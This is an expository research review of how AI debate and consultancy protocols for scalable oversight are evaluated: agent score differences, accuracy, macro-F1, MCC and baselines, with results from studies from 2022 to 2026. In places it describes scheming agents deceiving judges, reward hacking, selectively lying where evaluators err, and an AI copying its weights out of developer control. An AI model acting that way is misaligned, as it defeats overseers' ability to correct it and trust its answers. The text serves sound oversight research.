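Accuracy does better under assigned consultancy than OpenTrust might suggest. If the experimenter runs every question both ways, w is one half, and expected accuracy becomes

1/2 + (p(true) − p(false)) / 2.

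This is also a score difference, but the agent's score is the plain probability instead of its logarithm. An accuracy of 50% correctly shows that the judge gives truth no advantage. The serious misranking in the example comes from open consultancy, where the agent's own ability affects the average.

However, the choice of score still matters. A credulous judge with p(true) = 0.9 and p(false) = 0.5 and a sceptical one with 0.5 and 0.1 both have an expected accuracy of 70% under assigned consultancy. Their ASDs are 0.59 and 1.61, because the credulous judge is a little over half as likely to approve a false answer as a true one, while the sceptical judge is only a fifth as likely. The right score depends on how the developer rewards the agent. If the reward is the share of favourable votes, as it was for Kenton and colleagues in 2026, the plain difference in probability, which is 0.4 for both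 judges, describes the incentive better than the logarithmic one. If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, the ASD as first defined is the appropriate score.

The 2024 study had already raised the question of what accuracy is for. In a public discussion of the study, Kenton and colleagues said they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would get in training, and that the consultant's own accuracy was the better measure of its performance.

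### The 2025 experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented their measure, with an experiment demonstrating it, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The Claude models argued both with and without a calculator, while DeepSeek-V3 always went without because its tool use was unreliable. These models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so the results mainly illustrate how the measure behaves.

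| Protocol | Brier ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous or in turn, two or four turns | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, two or four turns, either party starting | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge alone has a positive ASD because an agent gets more credit for defending an answer that the judge already favours. A protocol therefore has to beat the judge's own score rather than zero. When the two probabilities add up to 1, the Brier ASD is 4p(true) − 2, so the lone judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. The simultaneous debates raised this to about 85% or 86%, a modest gain on problems that the judge could mostly solve unaided.

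In consultancy, the judge would have given a much better training signal by ignoring the consultant. Hearing a single argument barely changed the ASD, so one-sidedness alone does not explain the drop. Consultancy also let the judge ask questions and used a different prompt. The agents who made a single argument used the debate prompt, which told them that an opponent would argue the other side. The consultants' prompt told them that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The experiment can't show whether the questions or the instructions caused the drop.

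The sample of 100 questions is also too small to settle the ranking at the top. A rough calculation from the published scores, treating the questions as a random sample, gives the lone judge's ASD a standard error of about 0.11. Debate's lead of 0.13 to 0.19 is between one and two standard errors. The uncertainty about that lead may be smaller because every protocol used the same questions, but the lead is still weak evidence. Consultancy's deficit of roughly 0.9 is about eight standard errors and is very unlikely to be noise.

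Even this larger gap comes from one judge and one kind of problem. Doubling the number of turns made no difference to debate, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues thought it might with harder mathematics. They also called for more questions, more judges, and agents that reason at length before answering. The experiment covered only debate, consultancy and the two simpler protocols, so it left the framework's main aim, a fair ranking of debate against critiques, market making and other protocols, for later work. Experiments published in 2026 have mostly used other measures.

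### Macro-F1, the Matthews correlation and the base rate

In proposer-critic debate, the base rate is the share of the proposer's answers that are right. A judge who approves every answer appears more accurate as the base rate rises, so some researchers prefer macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the judge's approvals and one for its rejections. For approvals, precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge approves. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 score for rejections uses the same formula, with rejected answers in place of approved ones and wrong answers in place of right ones.

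A judge who approves 90% of answers at random will, on average, approve 90 of 100 right answers and 90 of 100 wrong ones. The approvals then have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.64. The rejections have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.17. Averaging the two F1 scores gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40. A judge who approves half of the answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50. Both judges are 50% accurate, but their macro-F1 scores differ by about ten points.

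If consultancy makes a judge more inclined to approve and debate makes it more even-handed, debate could score higher on macro-F1 without helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. This does not seem to explain the results of Elasky and colleagues. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected roughly as many right ones as before. Judges who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more of both.

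The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives both guessing judges a score of 0. It uses all four possible outcomes: right answers approved (TP), wrong answers approved (FP), right answers rejected (FN) and wrong answers rejected (TN). The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

and it runs from −1 to 1. Kenton and colleagues chose it in 2026 because it can detect an agent that exploits the judge in either direction, towards wrongful approval or wrongful rejection, and because an unequal mix of right and wrong answers affects it less than it affects accuracy. They defined reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training.

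The MCC still depends somewhat on the base rate. The table below adds a judge with some skill, which approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The last column shows Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves.

| Judge | Base rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, approves half | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
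| Guesses, approves 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled | 50% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same skilled judge | 90% | 79% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

When the proposer improves from 50% to 90%, this judge's accuracy rises and its macro-F1 and MCC fall, although its behaviour has not changed. Tracking a judge through training therefore requires tracking the base rate too. In the 2026 mathematics experiments, the model's accuracy stayed roughly between 65% and 75% near its best, and a change from 65% to 75% would lower the skilled judge's MCC only from 0.49 to 0.46. Once the model's accuracy began to fall, the change in base rate alone would have raised the MCC slightly. The MCC fell instead, so the judge itself was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

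Youden's J is closely related to the agent score difference (ASD). If the reward is the share of favourable votes, J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. But J compares answers to different questions. A model's wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, and they are usually sincere mistakes. The ASD compares a true and a false answer to the same question, and the agent is told to defend the false one. This removes the difference in difficulty but introduces an assumption about how well models lie.

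### Lies told on request

If a model instructed to defend a falsehood makes little effort, p(false) comes out too low, and the protocol seems to favour truth more than it would if the model tried harder. In the worked example, the judge gives the false answer a probability of 0.30 when a debater defends it. If training raised this to 0.45, the ASD would drop from 0.85 to 0.20.

There is some evidence that models argue less persuasively against their own views. Carro and colleagues asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed the same when the wording changed. All four won more debates when they defended their original position. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told their origin, it rated those against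 the arguer's own position as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Models may put plenty of effort into defending a position they reject and still lose. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the study measured the advantage of arguing for a position the model holds, rather than for one that is true.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that had to work around the same tendency. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies. Because developers had tuned the model to be truthful, the researchers worried that the debater on the false side would drift towards the true position and repeat it in different words. So they required each debater to keep to a consistent general view. For example, a debater that claimed American policy on supersonic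 aircraft in the 1970s was only about exploratory research had to argue as if no such aircraft had ever flown.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried to solve the problem by telling their debaters that the experiment would be invalid unless they argued as well as they could. That may not be enough for a model with a strong tendency to be honest. It is better to train the agent to argue convincingly for both sides before measuring the difference. Similarly, Fabien Roger argues in *Open consultancy* (2024) that letting a potentially deceptive model choose its side can work as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

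The objection is no reason to prefer accuracy to the ASD in assigned debate or assigned consultancy. Both make a model defend the wrong answer, and a weak defence inflates accuracy too. Open protocols avoid the problem only by letting the model argue for the answer it already prefers, so their accuracy is poor evidence of what a deceptive model could get away with.

In the GSM8K experiment, the agent had to defend one prepared wrong answer. A model that was free to choose could look for the falsehood that the judge would find most convincing. The measured ASD therefore estimates the advantage of truth over one particular falsehood, and the advantage over the most convincing one available may be smaller.

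### Rare failures

A protocol's average ASD can be high even if it fails badly on a few questions. Suppose the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.7 on 99 questions out of 100 and only 0.1 on the last. The average ASD is 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 it would be if the truth got 0.7 on every question. The average is a poor guide if the last question is whether a piece of code is safe to run. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example, in which a single vulnerable program lets an AI system copy its own weights out of the developer's control. They suggest that future work look at a protocol's worst ASDs.

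The rare cases matter more if the agent can recognise them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that honesty may remain an agent's best policy if the evaluators' mistakes are random, but that an agent that learns what causes the mistakes may have an incentive to exploit them. If a protocol has a positive average ASD but a negative ASD on 10% of questions, an agent that can't tell which questions those are does best to be honest on every question. An agent that can tell does best to lie on those 10%. The share of questions with a negative ASD is therefore worth reporting alongside the average. It is closer to what a safety argument needs, since Buhl and colleagues aim to show that a trained system's error rate is below some small limit.

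A worst-case figure, such as the lowest of 100 measured values, is very sensitive to noise and badly written questions, and it tends to fall as researchers add questions. A test on ordinary questions also can't include every rare situation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that for oversight in general, a limited amount of expensive oversight is probably enough to prevent harm in the average case, but not necessarily in rare cases unlike those seen in training.

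### Questions without an answer key

The ASD requires a true and a false answer to each question, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Accuracy, macro-F1 and the MCC have the same limitation. All four can test a protocol on questions with known answers, but researchers then have to argue that the result carries over to questions whose answers are unknown.

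Buhl and colleagues' safety case compares the debate with a hypothetical truth-finding process that would take too many resources to run. If training leads the agents to give the same outputs as that process would, and the process is reliable, the outputs are true. This requires no answer key, but the match has to be argued from theory, because nobody can run the process to compare the outputs. The ASD can still extend to tasks whose answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, as long as someone can rate them.

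A protocol can also encourage true answers and still fail as oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes agents that argue honestly and within the rules while using the transcript to disclose information they should not. Judge accuracy and the ASD could both be excellent in such a debate, since they measure only which answer the judge believes.

### When a person only needs help deciding

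Zhang and colleagues study a person who only has to accept or reject one answer. That person wants to be right as often as possible, and the ASD can be misleading for this purpose. In the worked example, open consultancy has an ASD of 0 and gives the person an 80% chance of being right, while debate has an ASD of 0.85 and gives a 70% chance. If the consultant is no more likely to be wrong on this question than on others, the person should listen to the consultant.

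Accuracy is therefore the natural measure in experiments on human decisions. Carro and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With an assigned consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so the figures show how far debate can correct mistaken beliefs and do not estimate how accurate people would be in everyday use.

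Even when accuracy is the right measure, a protocol has to be compared with simply accepting the AI's answers. In the experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three out of four, and told participants that it was usually right. With its help, people were 71% accurate, up from about 56% on their own. Under OpenTrust, they would have accepted every answer and scored 75%. Comparing the protocol only with unaided people would have made it look successful, even though OpenTrust would have beaten it.

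The same researchers re-examined the sandwiching data from 2022, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On the specialist exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. A person who knows 40% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 70% of the time would score 82%, better than either alone, without ever catching the model in a mistake. This weakens the earlier trial's protection against OpenTrust, because beating the model's own score does not prove that anyone was checking it. The benefit of this strategy also shrinks as models come to know everything their users know.

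Accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong is more informative than overall accuracy for a person who wants to catch errors. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who first read an argument for each answer did better on the questions the model got wrong than participants who only chatted with the model, although the two groups did not differ reliably overall. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

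A protocol meant to help a person can also end up being used to train a model. If developers later reward a model based on which answers people accepted or rejected, the ASD matters again, even if those people never intended to train anything.

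## Baselines and who chooses the side to argue

How much debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. After reading debates, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Judges working alone scored 60% and 48%, so debate seems to add 28 points for both. Judges who questioned a consultant assigned an answer to argue for scored 78% and 54%. Against that baseline, debate adds 10 points for people and 22 for models.

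Researchers have used six baselines, and each gives "debate works" a different meaning.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures | Whom it handicaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering without the source text | The question | The value of any help from a stronger model | The judge, who may have to guess |
| Direct answering with the source text | The question and the full text | What the judge loses by getting the evidence through agents | Debate, whose judge sees only quotations |
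| Assigned consultancy | One argument, for the wrong answer half the time | The value of an opponent when nobody can trust the agent | Consultancy |
| Open consultancy | One argument, for the answer the agent prefers | The value of an opponent in ordinary use | Debate, if the score is accuracy and the agent is usually right |
| Double consultancy | Two arguments that the agents write separately | The value of letting the agents answer each other | Agents whose best points are replies |
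| Bare verdict | The agent's answer with no defence of it | The value of arguing at all | Agents whose answers need explaining |

Direct answering is a fair baseline for two-option questions, where a judge who knows nothing scores 50%, but a poor one when the task is to write a program or fill in a grid. The judge working alone then has to solve the problem, while the judge of a debate only has to rule on a finished answer. In the logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, the judge solved 12.5% by itself but could have been right 62.5% of the time by approving every answer the agent proposed. A protocol could therefore beat direct answering by 50 points even if the judge approved everything. Elasky and colleagues use direct answering only to gauge how hard the tasks are.

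Assigned consultancy has the opposite weakness, because a judge who tends to agree with the consultant does very badly. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant defended the wrong answer on half the questions, so such a judge can be at most 60% accurate, even if every argument it rejects is false. Almost any protocol that stops the judge from agreeing by default will do better.

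The bare verdict is the closest of the six to ordinary RLAIF, in which one model scores another's answer. A comparison with it can overturn a result that looked good against consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on hard mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120B as the agent and gpt-oss-20B as the judge. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with open consultancy, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer. The consultant's speeches had misled the judge, so debate beat consultancy without helping the judge.

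Double consultancy comes in two forms. If the two consultants must defend opposite answers, the judge hears both sides, as in debate, but neither consultant can reply to the other. If each defends the answer it chose, they may argue for the same one. Elasky and colleagues tested the second form on programming problems to check whether debate did well merely because two agents do more computing than one. Adding a second consultant did not provide the benefit of adding a critic. With their stronger pair of models, it changed macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which is within the noise, and with the weaker pair it lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638.

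### The 2024 comparison

The widest early test of these baselines was the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used about five million model calls across nine tasks. All of its models are now obsolete, but later researchers borrowed much of its design.

Three of the tasks were hidden-text, with questions about stories, Wikipedia articles and expert explanations of difficult science problems. Five were visible, covering general exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and the same science problems without the explanations. The ninth used college questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one that could read images.

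Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols: direct answering with and without the source text, assigned and open consultancy, and assigned and open debate. Agents could write at most 150 words per turn. In debates, they wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the one Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive. On hidden-text tasks, a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the text, so the judge could at least catch invented quotations.

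| Debate compared with | Hidden-text tasks | Visible text tasks | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | Better | Better | Ahead, on weak statistical evidence |
| Judge alone, without the source | Better, except with Gemma 7B | Better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear difference |
| Judge alone, with the source | Worse | No source to read | No source to read |
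| Open consultancy, on all questions | Worse | About equal with the strongest judge, worse with weaker ones | About equal |
| Open consultancy, on questions the agent got wrong | Much better | Much better | Much better |

The last two rows concern open debate, in which only one debater picks its side. Depending on the row, debate does better everywhere, does better only when the judge lacks the text, or does worse. Kenton and colleagues thought assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Strong evidence for debate would have been a significant lead over judges working alone, or even parity with judges who could read the source, and they reported seeing neither. They suspected this was partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates.

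On tasks where the judge can see everything, debate had little or no advantage over the judge working alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did better alone, perhaps because it was too weak to learn anything from the arguments. The two judges of intermediate strength are the best model of a person supervising a stronger system. With debate, GPT-3.5 gained slightly (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain could have been chance (p = 0.1). On image questions, consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols according to the main text, but an appendix reports no clear difference between consultancy and debate on the only image task.

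Kenton and colleagues also varied the procedure, with little effect. Showing the judge worked examples, choosing the best of four speeches, letting debaters take turns and swapping the order of the answers made no consistent difference. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict either made no difference or made results worse, possibly because a weak judge then trusted its own reasoning over the better reasoning it had just read.

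Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also had no significant effect. In a simultaneous debate, the agents write their first speeches without seeing each other's, so a one-round debate differs from a double consultancy on opposite sides only in the prompt. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy in this study probably came from showing the judge both sides, since the replies added no measurable benefit. If so, the lead should carry over to any protocol that shows the judge both sides, but it is not evidence for the mechanism Irving and colleagues proposed, in which each agent exposes the flaws in the other's argument.

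Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and the judge often seems to have been at fault. In eleven of the twelve debates on formal logic, it chose wrongly because of its own logical mistakes, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. The twelve on common misconceptions failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side had found a reading that supported its answer.

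To test whether better debaters help the judge, Kenton and colleagues had four models debate one another in one-round debates, entering Gemini 1.5 Pro a second time with the best-of-four method. They rated each entrant from its wins and losses, as in chess. All of them won more often when defending the right answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on hidden-text tasks, but on visible tasks the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied little. The improvement was smaller and less consistent than the one Khan and colleagues found on stories alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when it can't look up the evidence itself.

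### When the agent defends its own answer

For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused arguments from the assigned runs instead of generating new ones. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the runs in which the side it had to defend matched its answer. The "open" consultant therefore never chose its side. Its prompt assigned one and stated that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

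In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong consultants. In open debate, it followed a wrong agent far less often but was slightly less willing to accept a right one. Which protocol has the higher overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the agent is right. If the agent is right on 88% of questions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on hidden-text tasks, each point of accuracy that debate loses on questions the agent gets right must be offset by a gain of 88/12, or about 7.3 points, on questions the agent gets wrong. The required gain is 5.3 points at 84%, its share on visible text tasks, and 2.4 points at 71%, its share on image questions. This may be why open consultancy was ahead on hidden-text tasks but only level with open debate on images. With an agent that is right 97% of the time, the required gain would be 32 points.

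Much of the difference between assigned and open consultancy therefore comes from how much weight the average gives to cases where the consultant argues for the right answer. If experimenters report the judge's accuracy separately for consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, readers can calculate the average for sides assigned by coin toss, chosen by today's model or chosen by a much better one. The agent score difference does not depend on these weights.

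The questions also differ, and reweighting can't correct for that. When consultants were right, judges did about equally well with assigned and open ones, but when consultants were wrong, judges did worse with open ones. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a model choosing its own side gets hard questions wrong, while a coin toss puts the consultant on the wrong side of easy and hard questions alike. Assigned consultancy therefore overstates how well judges catch sincere mistakes. It may be a better guide to how well they catch deliberate lies, since an agent could lie about easy questions too.

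### The case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger urged researchers to replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy as the standard baseline, and to check that debate, which is more complicated, beats it. Roger meant open consultancy as a training method. The agent picks a side and justifies it, and its reward is the judge's estimate of how likely that side is to be right. After training, the developer takes the agent's choice as the answer, without a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the same name, but they tested an agent that hadn't been trained this way and scored the judge, so their results neither support nor refute Roger's proposal.

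Roger argues that training limits the risk of letting an AI system choose its side, even if the system is scheming, that is, behaving well in training in order to gain power later. If training has made the agent maximise its reward, it argues for whichever answer it can make more convincing to the judge, so it tells the truth whenever that is the true answer. Assigned consultancy does better than chance only under the same condition. If the agent can make both answers equally convincing, a scheming agent in open consultancy can choose the wrong one every time, while assigned consultancy is right half the time. But Roger argues that a developer who knew the judge had no signal on a question should toss a coin instead of using the AI.

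Roger also claimed that open consultancy can beat debate, and gave three simplified cases. In one, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but chance matters much more. If the averages differ by 0.2 and each argument varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the true argument is more convincing only 56% of the time, so a judge comparing the two does barely better than chance. An agent that can't predict this variation still gets more reward on average by arguing for the truth, and after enough training it always argues for the truth.

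In the second case, the judge understands only Spanish and almost every quotation is in English. The debaters' quotations rarely help the judge, so debate reaches the right answer about half the time. A consultant who doesn't know about the judge's limitation does best by always telling the truth, in case the text is one the judge can read.

The third concerns reasoning before answering. When a question requires a long calculation whose result nobody can guess, an open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result. An assigned agent has no reason to begin an honest calculation, because half the time the result would support its opponent.

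Roger also argues that open consultancy is realistic. It resembles instruction training with RLHF, where the model writes the answer it expects to score well and nobody assigns it a side. It also resembles everyday use because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge hearing a single consultant. The experiments in *Confirmation bias* therefore started from open consultancy and tested additions to it. On this view, assigned consultancy is an odd stand-in for RLHF, as Kenton and colleagues used it in 2024 and Carro and colleagues did in 2026. Kenton and colleagues, though, meant it to represent only the worst case of RLHF.

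If developers also train the judge in open consultancy, the judge can learn that the consultant is usually right and end up trusting it completely. The agent then gets full reward for everything, as under OpenTrust. Roger's remedy is to keep the open protocol for the agent but train the judge on assigned consultancy, so that it scores each argument as if a coin flip had picked the side.

Roger gave a 70% probability that, with reinforcement learning, open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the reading task that Khan and colleagues used. Roger gave a 50% probability that a version in which the agent reasons before choosing would beat both on hard science questions. These forecasts do not apply to experiments that only prompt the models.

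### The case for assigned sides

One of the researchers behind the earlier assigned-role experiments replied in the comments on Roger's post that nobody would use a consultant whose side is chosen by coin toss to answer real questions. The coin toss is there to measure how much useful information a protocol gives the judge. Anyone who defers to an RLHF-trained model that is right 90% of the time gets 90% accuracy, as under OpenTrust. Debate between assigned sides has no such advantage, so comparing the two would mix the quality of the oversight with the quality of the model. Starting both protocols at 50% removes the advantage and makes small effects easier to see.

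The same comment disputed that the advantages Roger described are specific to consultancy. A model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win and could reason before choosing, so the fair comparison is between open debate and open consultancy. Roger accepted the point about choosing the answer and distinguished two goals, which explains much of the disagreement. Someone who wants good answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative, which may be open consultancy, while someone trying to make debate itself work can learn more from assigned consultancy, which Roger called a debugging baseline.

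Akbir Khan, the first author of the experiment on stories, objected that Roger's mathematics treated c(true) and c(false) as properties of the arguments, when how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Khan could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is irrational and another that it is rational, and a judge who read only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. Consultancy doesn't force that comparison, and Khan saw no reason to expect c(true) to exceed c(false) there. An earlier study of human consultants gives this some support. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' mistakes in that study arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

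Khan argued that assigned consultancy is clearly better when false arguments are as convincing as true ones, because a scheming agent that can choose its side will take every opportunity to mislead. Khan thought open consultancy suited AI control, the study of how to use models safely on the assumption that they may be scheming. In scalable oversight, the main difficulty is that the judge knows too little to evaluate the arguments.

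Suppose the truth is more convincing than the falsehood on 80% of questions and no more convincing on the other 20%. A fully trained open consultant that wants to deceive is right on the 80% and wrong on the rest. In assigned consultancy, a judge who believes true arguments 90% of the time and false ones 50% of the time on the 80% is right on 70% of those questions and on half of the others, or 66% overall. Open consultancy therefore has the higher average accuracy, 80% to 66%, which supports Roger's position. But the open consultant's mistakes all fall on questions where it can successfully deceive the judge, and it can choose to argue for the false answer. The main issue is whether anyone can identify those questions beforehand. Roger thought this should be possible, but conceded that the post may have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy, and that debate would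 probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AI systems.

A model that is free to choose its side may not choose sincerely. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues let models choose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's own view. In both debate and consultancy, the models tended to choose the position that the judge was likely to favour. So even without training, an "open" agent may be choosing the side that will persuade the judge. Roger's scheme relies on this behaviour, which leads to the truth only if the truth is more persuasive.

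Assigning sides also makes for a weak adversarial test if the model argues poorly for wrong answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who could not program judged questions about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now outdated, would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

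### The dispute in 2026

In a post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako did not assign sides, partly because they did not think developers should train models to argue for wrong positions. In their main design, two agents each wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either protocol in nearly every condition.

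The main failure came when both debaters were wrong, which can't happen in an assigned debate over two options because one option is always right. When GPT-5-mini debaters had both written faulty code, the GPT-5-nano judge's accuracy was 11%, compared with 62% when the two had argued separately as consultants. After seeing each debater answer the other's objections, the judge apparently concluded that one of them had to be right. That inference is sound in an assigned debate, but not when the judge is supervising a model that can write anything. An advantage for assigned debate may therefore not carry over to debates in which the agents write their own answers.

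Elasky and Nakasako then moved to proposer-critic debate. At Zac Kenton's suggestion, they let the critic agree with the proposer, because requiring the critic to object would make the comparison with open consultancy less fair. With this design and stronger models, debate beat open consultancy for most pairings.

A commenter named Julian, who had worked on the earlier adversarial experiments, questioned whether this was debate, writing that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Julian granted that open consultancy seemed more realistic in some ways, but argued that scalable oversight has to test the adversarial setting and that anything else is experimenting with ways to prompt a grader. Julian also worried that macro-F1 could make debate look better even if both judges were guessing, because a consultancy judge says yes more often.

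In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score on one set of programming problems if they guessed at random but approved answers as often as the real judges did. The debate judge would score 0.498 and the consultancy judge 0.487, so guessing would explain about one point of the 14-point gap between debate and consultancy. Debate's lead in plain accuracy on those problems was 7.6 points.

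They acknowledged that their protocol was not adversarial and described how they might reward the agents in training. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains or loses unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. They hoped to train models in this game and in the adversarial one.

Under such rules, the freedom to agree may matter less than it seems. Without an answer key, the judge's verdict has to decide who was wrong. A critic then gains by objecting whenever the judge will believe the objection, and risks a penalty by agreeing with an answer the judge will reject. Training would push the critic towards whichever stance the judge will accept, the same pressure a debater with an assigned side faces.

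## What the judge cannot see and who the judge is

Every experiment on oversight needs a judge who is weaker than the agent, and experimenters have to create that weakness. They can hide a text from the judge, use a less capable model, withhold a tool such as a calculator, or recruit people who know little about the subject. The judge lacks something different in each case, so different kinds of help are useful.

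| What the judge lacks | Example | What helps the judge | Protocols likely to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source text | Stories that only the agents can read | A genuine quotation | Those in which agents who have read the text can quote it |
| Ability | A small model judging a larger model's programs | An error or counterexample that the judge can check | Those with a critic able to find one |
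| Tools | Agents with a calculator and a judge without one | A calculation split into steps simple enough to redo | Those that break an answer into parts |
| Expertise | Members of the public judging questions of law or surgery | Background facts, and a reason to believe them | Those in which the judge can ask questions or hear a rival account |

Quotations help most when the judge can't see the text, because they supply facts the judge lacks. Suppose a question asks whether a character knew that a letter was forged, and one sentence in the story settles it. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. Once a debater quotes the sentence and software confirms that it appears in the story, the judge knows almost as much as the agents on that point, without having to reason any better. On the coat question, quoting the percentages adds nothing because the judge already has both. The judge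 needs someone to point out that the 20% cut applies to the raised price, and then has to follow the argument.

The way experimenters create the gap can therefore decide which protocol wins. Suppose one protocol has two agents who submit only quotations, and another has a critic who checks the reasoning in an answer without access to any source. The first would do better in tests on stories and the second in tests on logic puzzles, so neither ranking would carry over to the other task.

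Elasky and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that debate's advantage on stories weakened when judges could read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues fits this, since debate's clearest gains over a judge working alone came on tasks where the judge could not see the text. Carro and colleagues add in their 2026 study that the reading questions are not especially complex in themselves. A far more capable AI system would probably outdo people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge at once, and a test in which the agent's main advantage is having read a text covers only a small part of that.

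### Early studies with human judges

Two early studies using long texts seemed to disagree. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better than with a single consultant. Both results are now of historical interest, since neither study tested anything like today's AI systems.

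Carro and colleagues describe the 2022 debates as short and lacking full access to the information, whereas the 2023 debates were interactive and the debaters could read the source. Longer exchanges, better-informed debaters and the judge's questions may all have helped, but the two results aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

The two studies also measured success differently. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked whether debate made judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked whether debate beat a consultant who was assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. This assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so the same debates could fail the 2022 test and pass the 2023 one. Later experiments, including those by Khan, Kenton, Carro and their colleagues, also used the 2023 baseline.

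### A judge who can see the whole problem

In the main experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge read the same problem and proposed answer as the critic. They compared proposer-critic debate, with two rounds of speeches, to open consultancy. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, on which an answer was correct if the program passed hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it exactly to a new grid.

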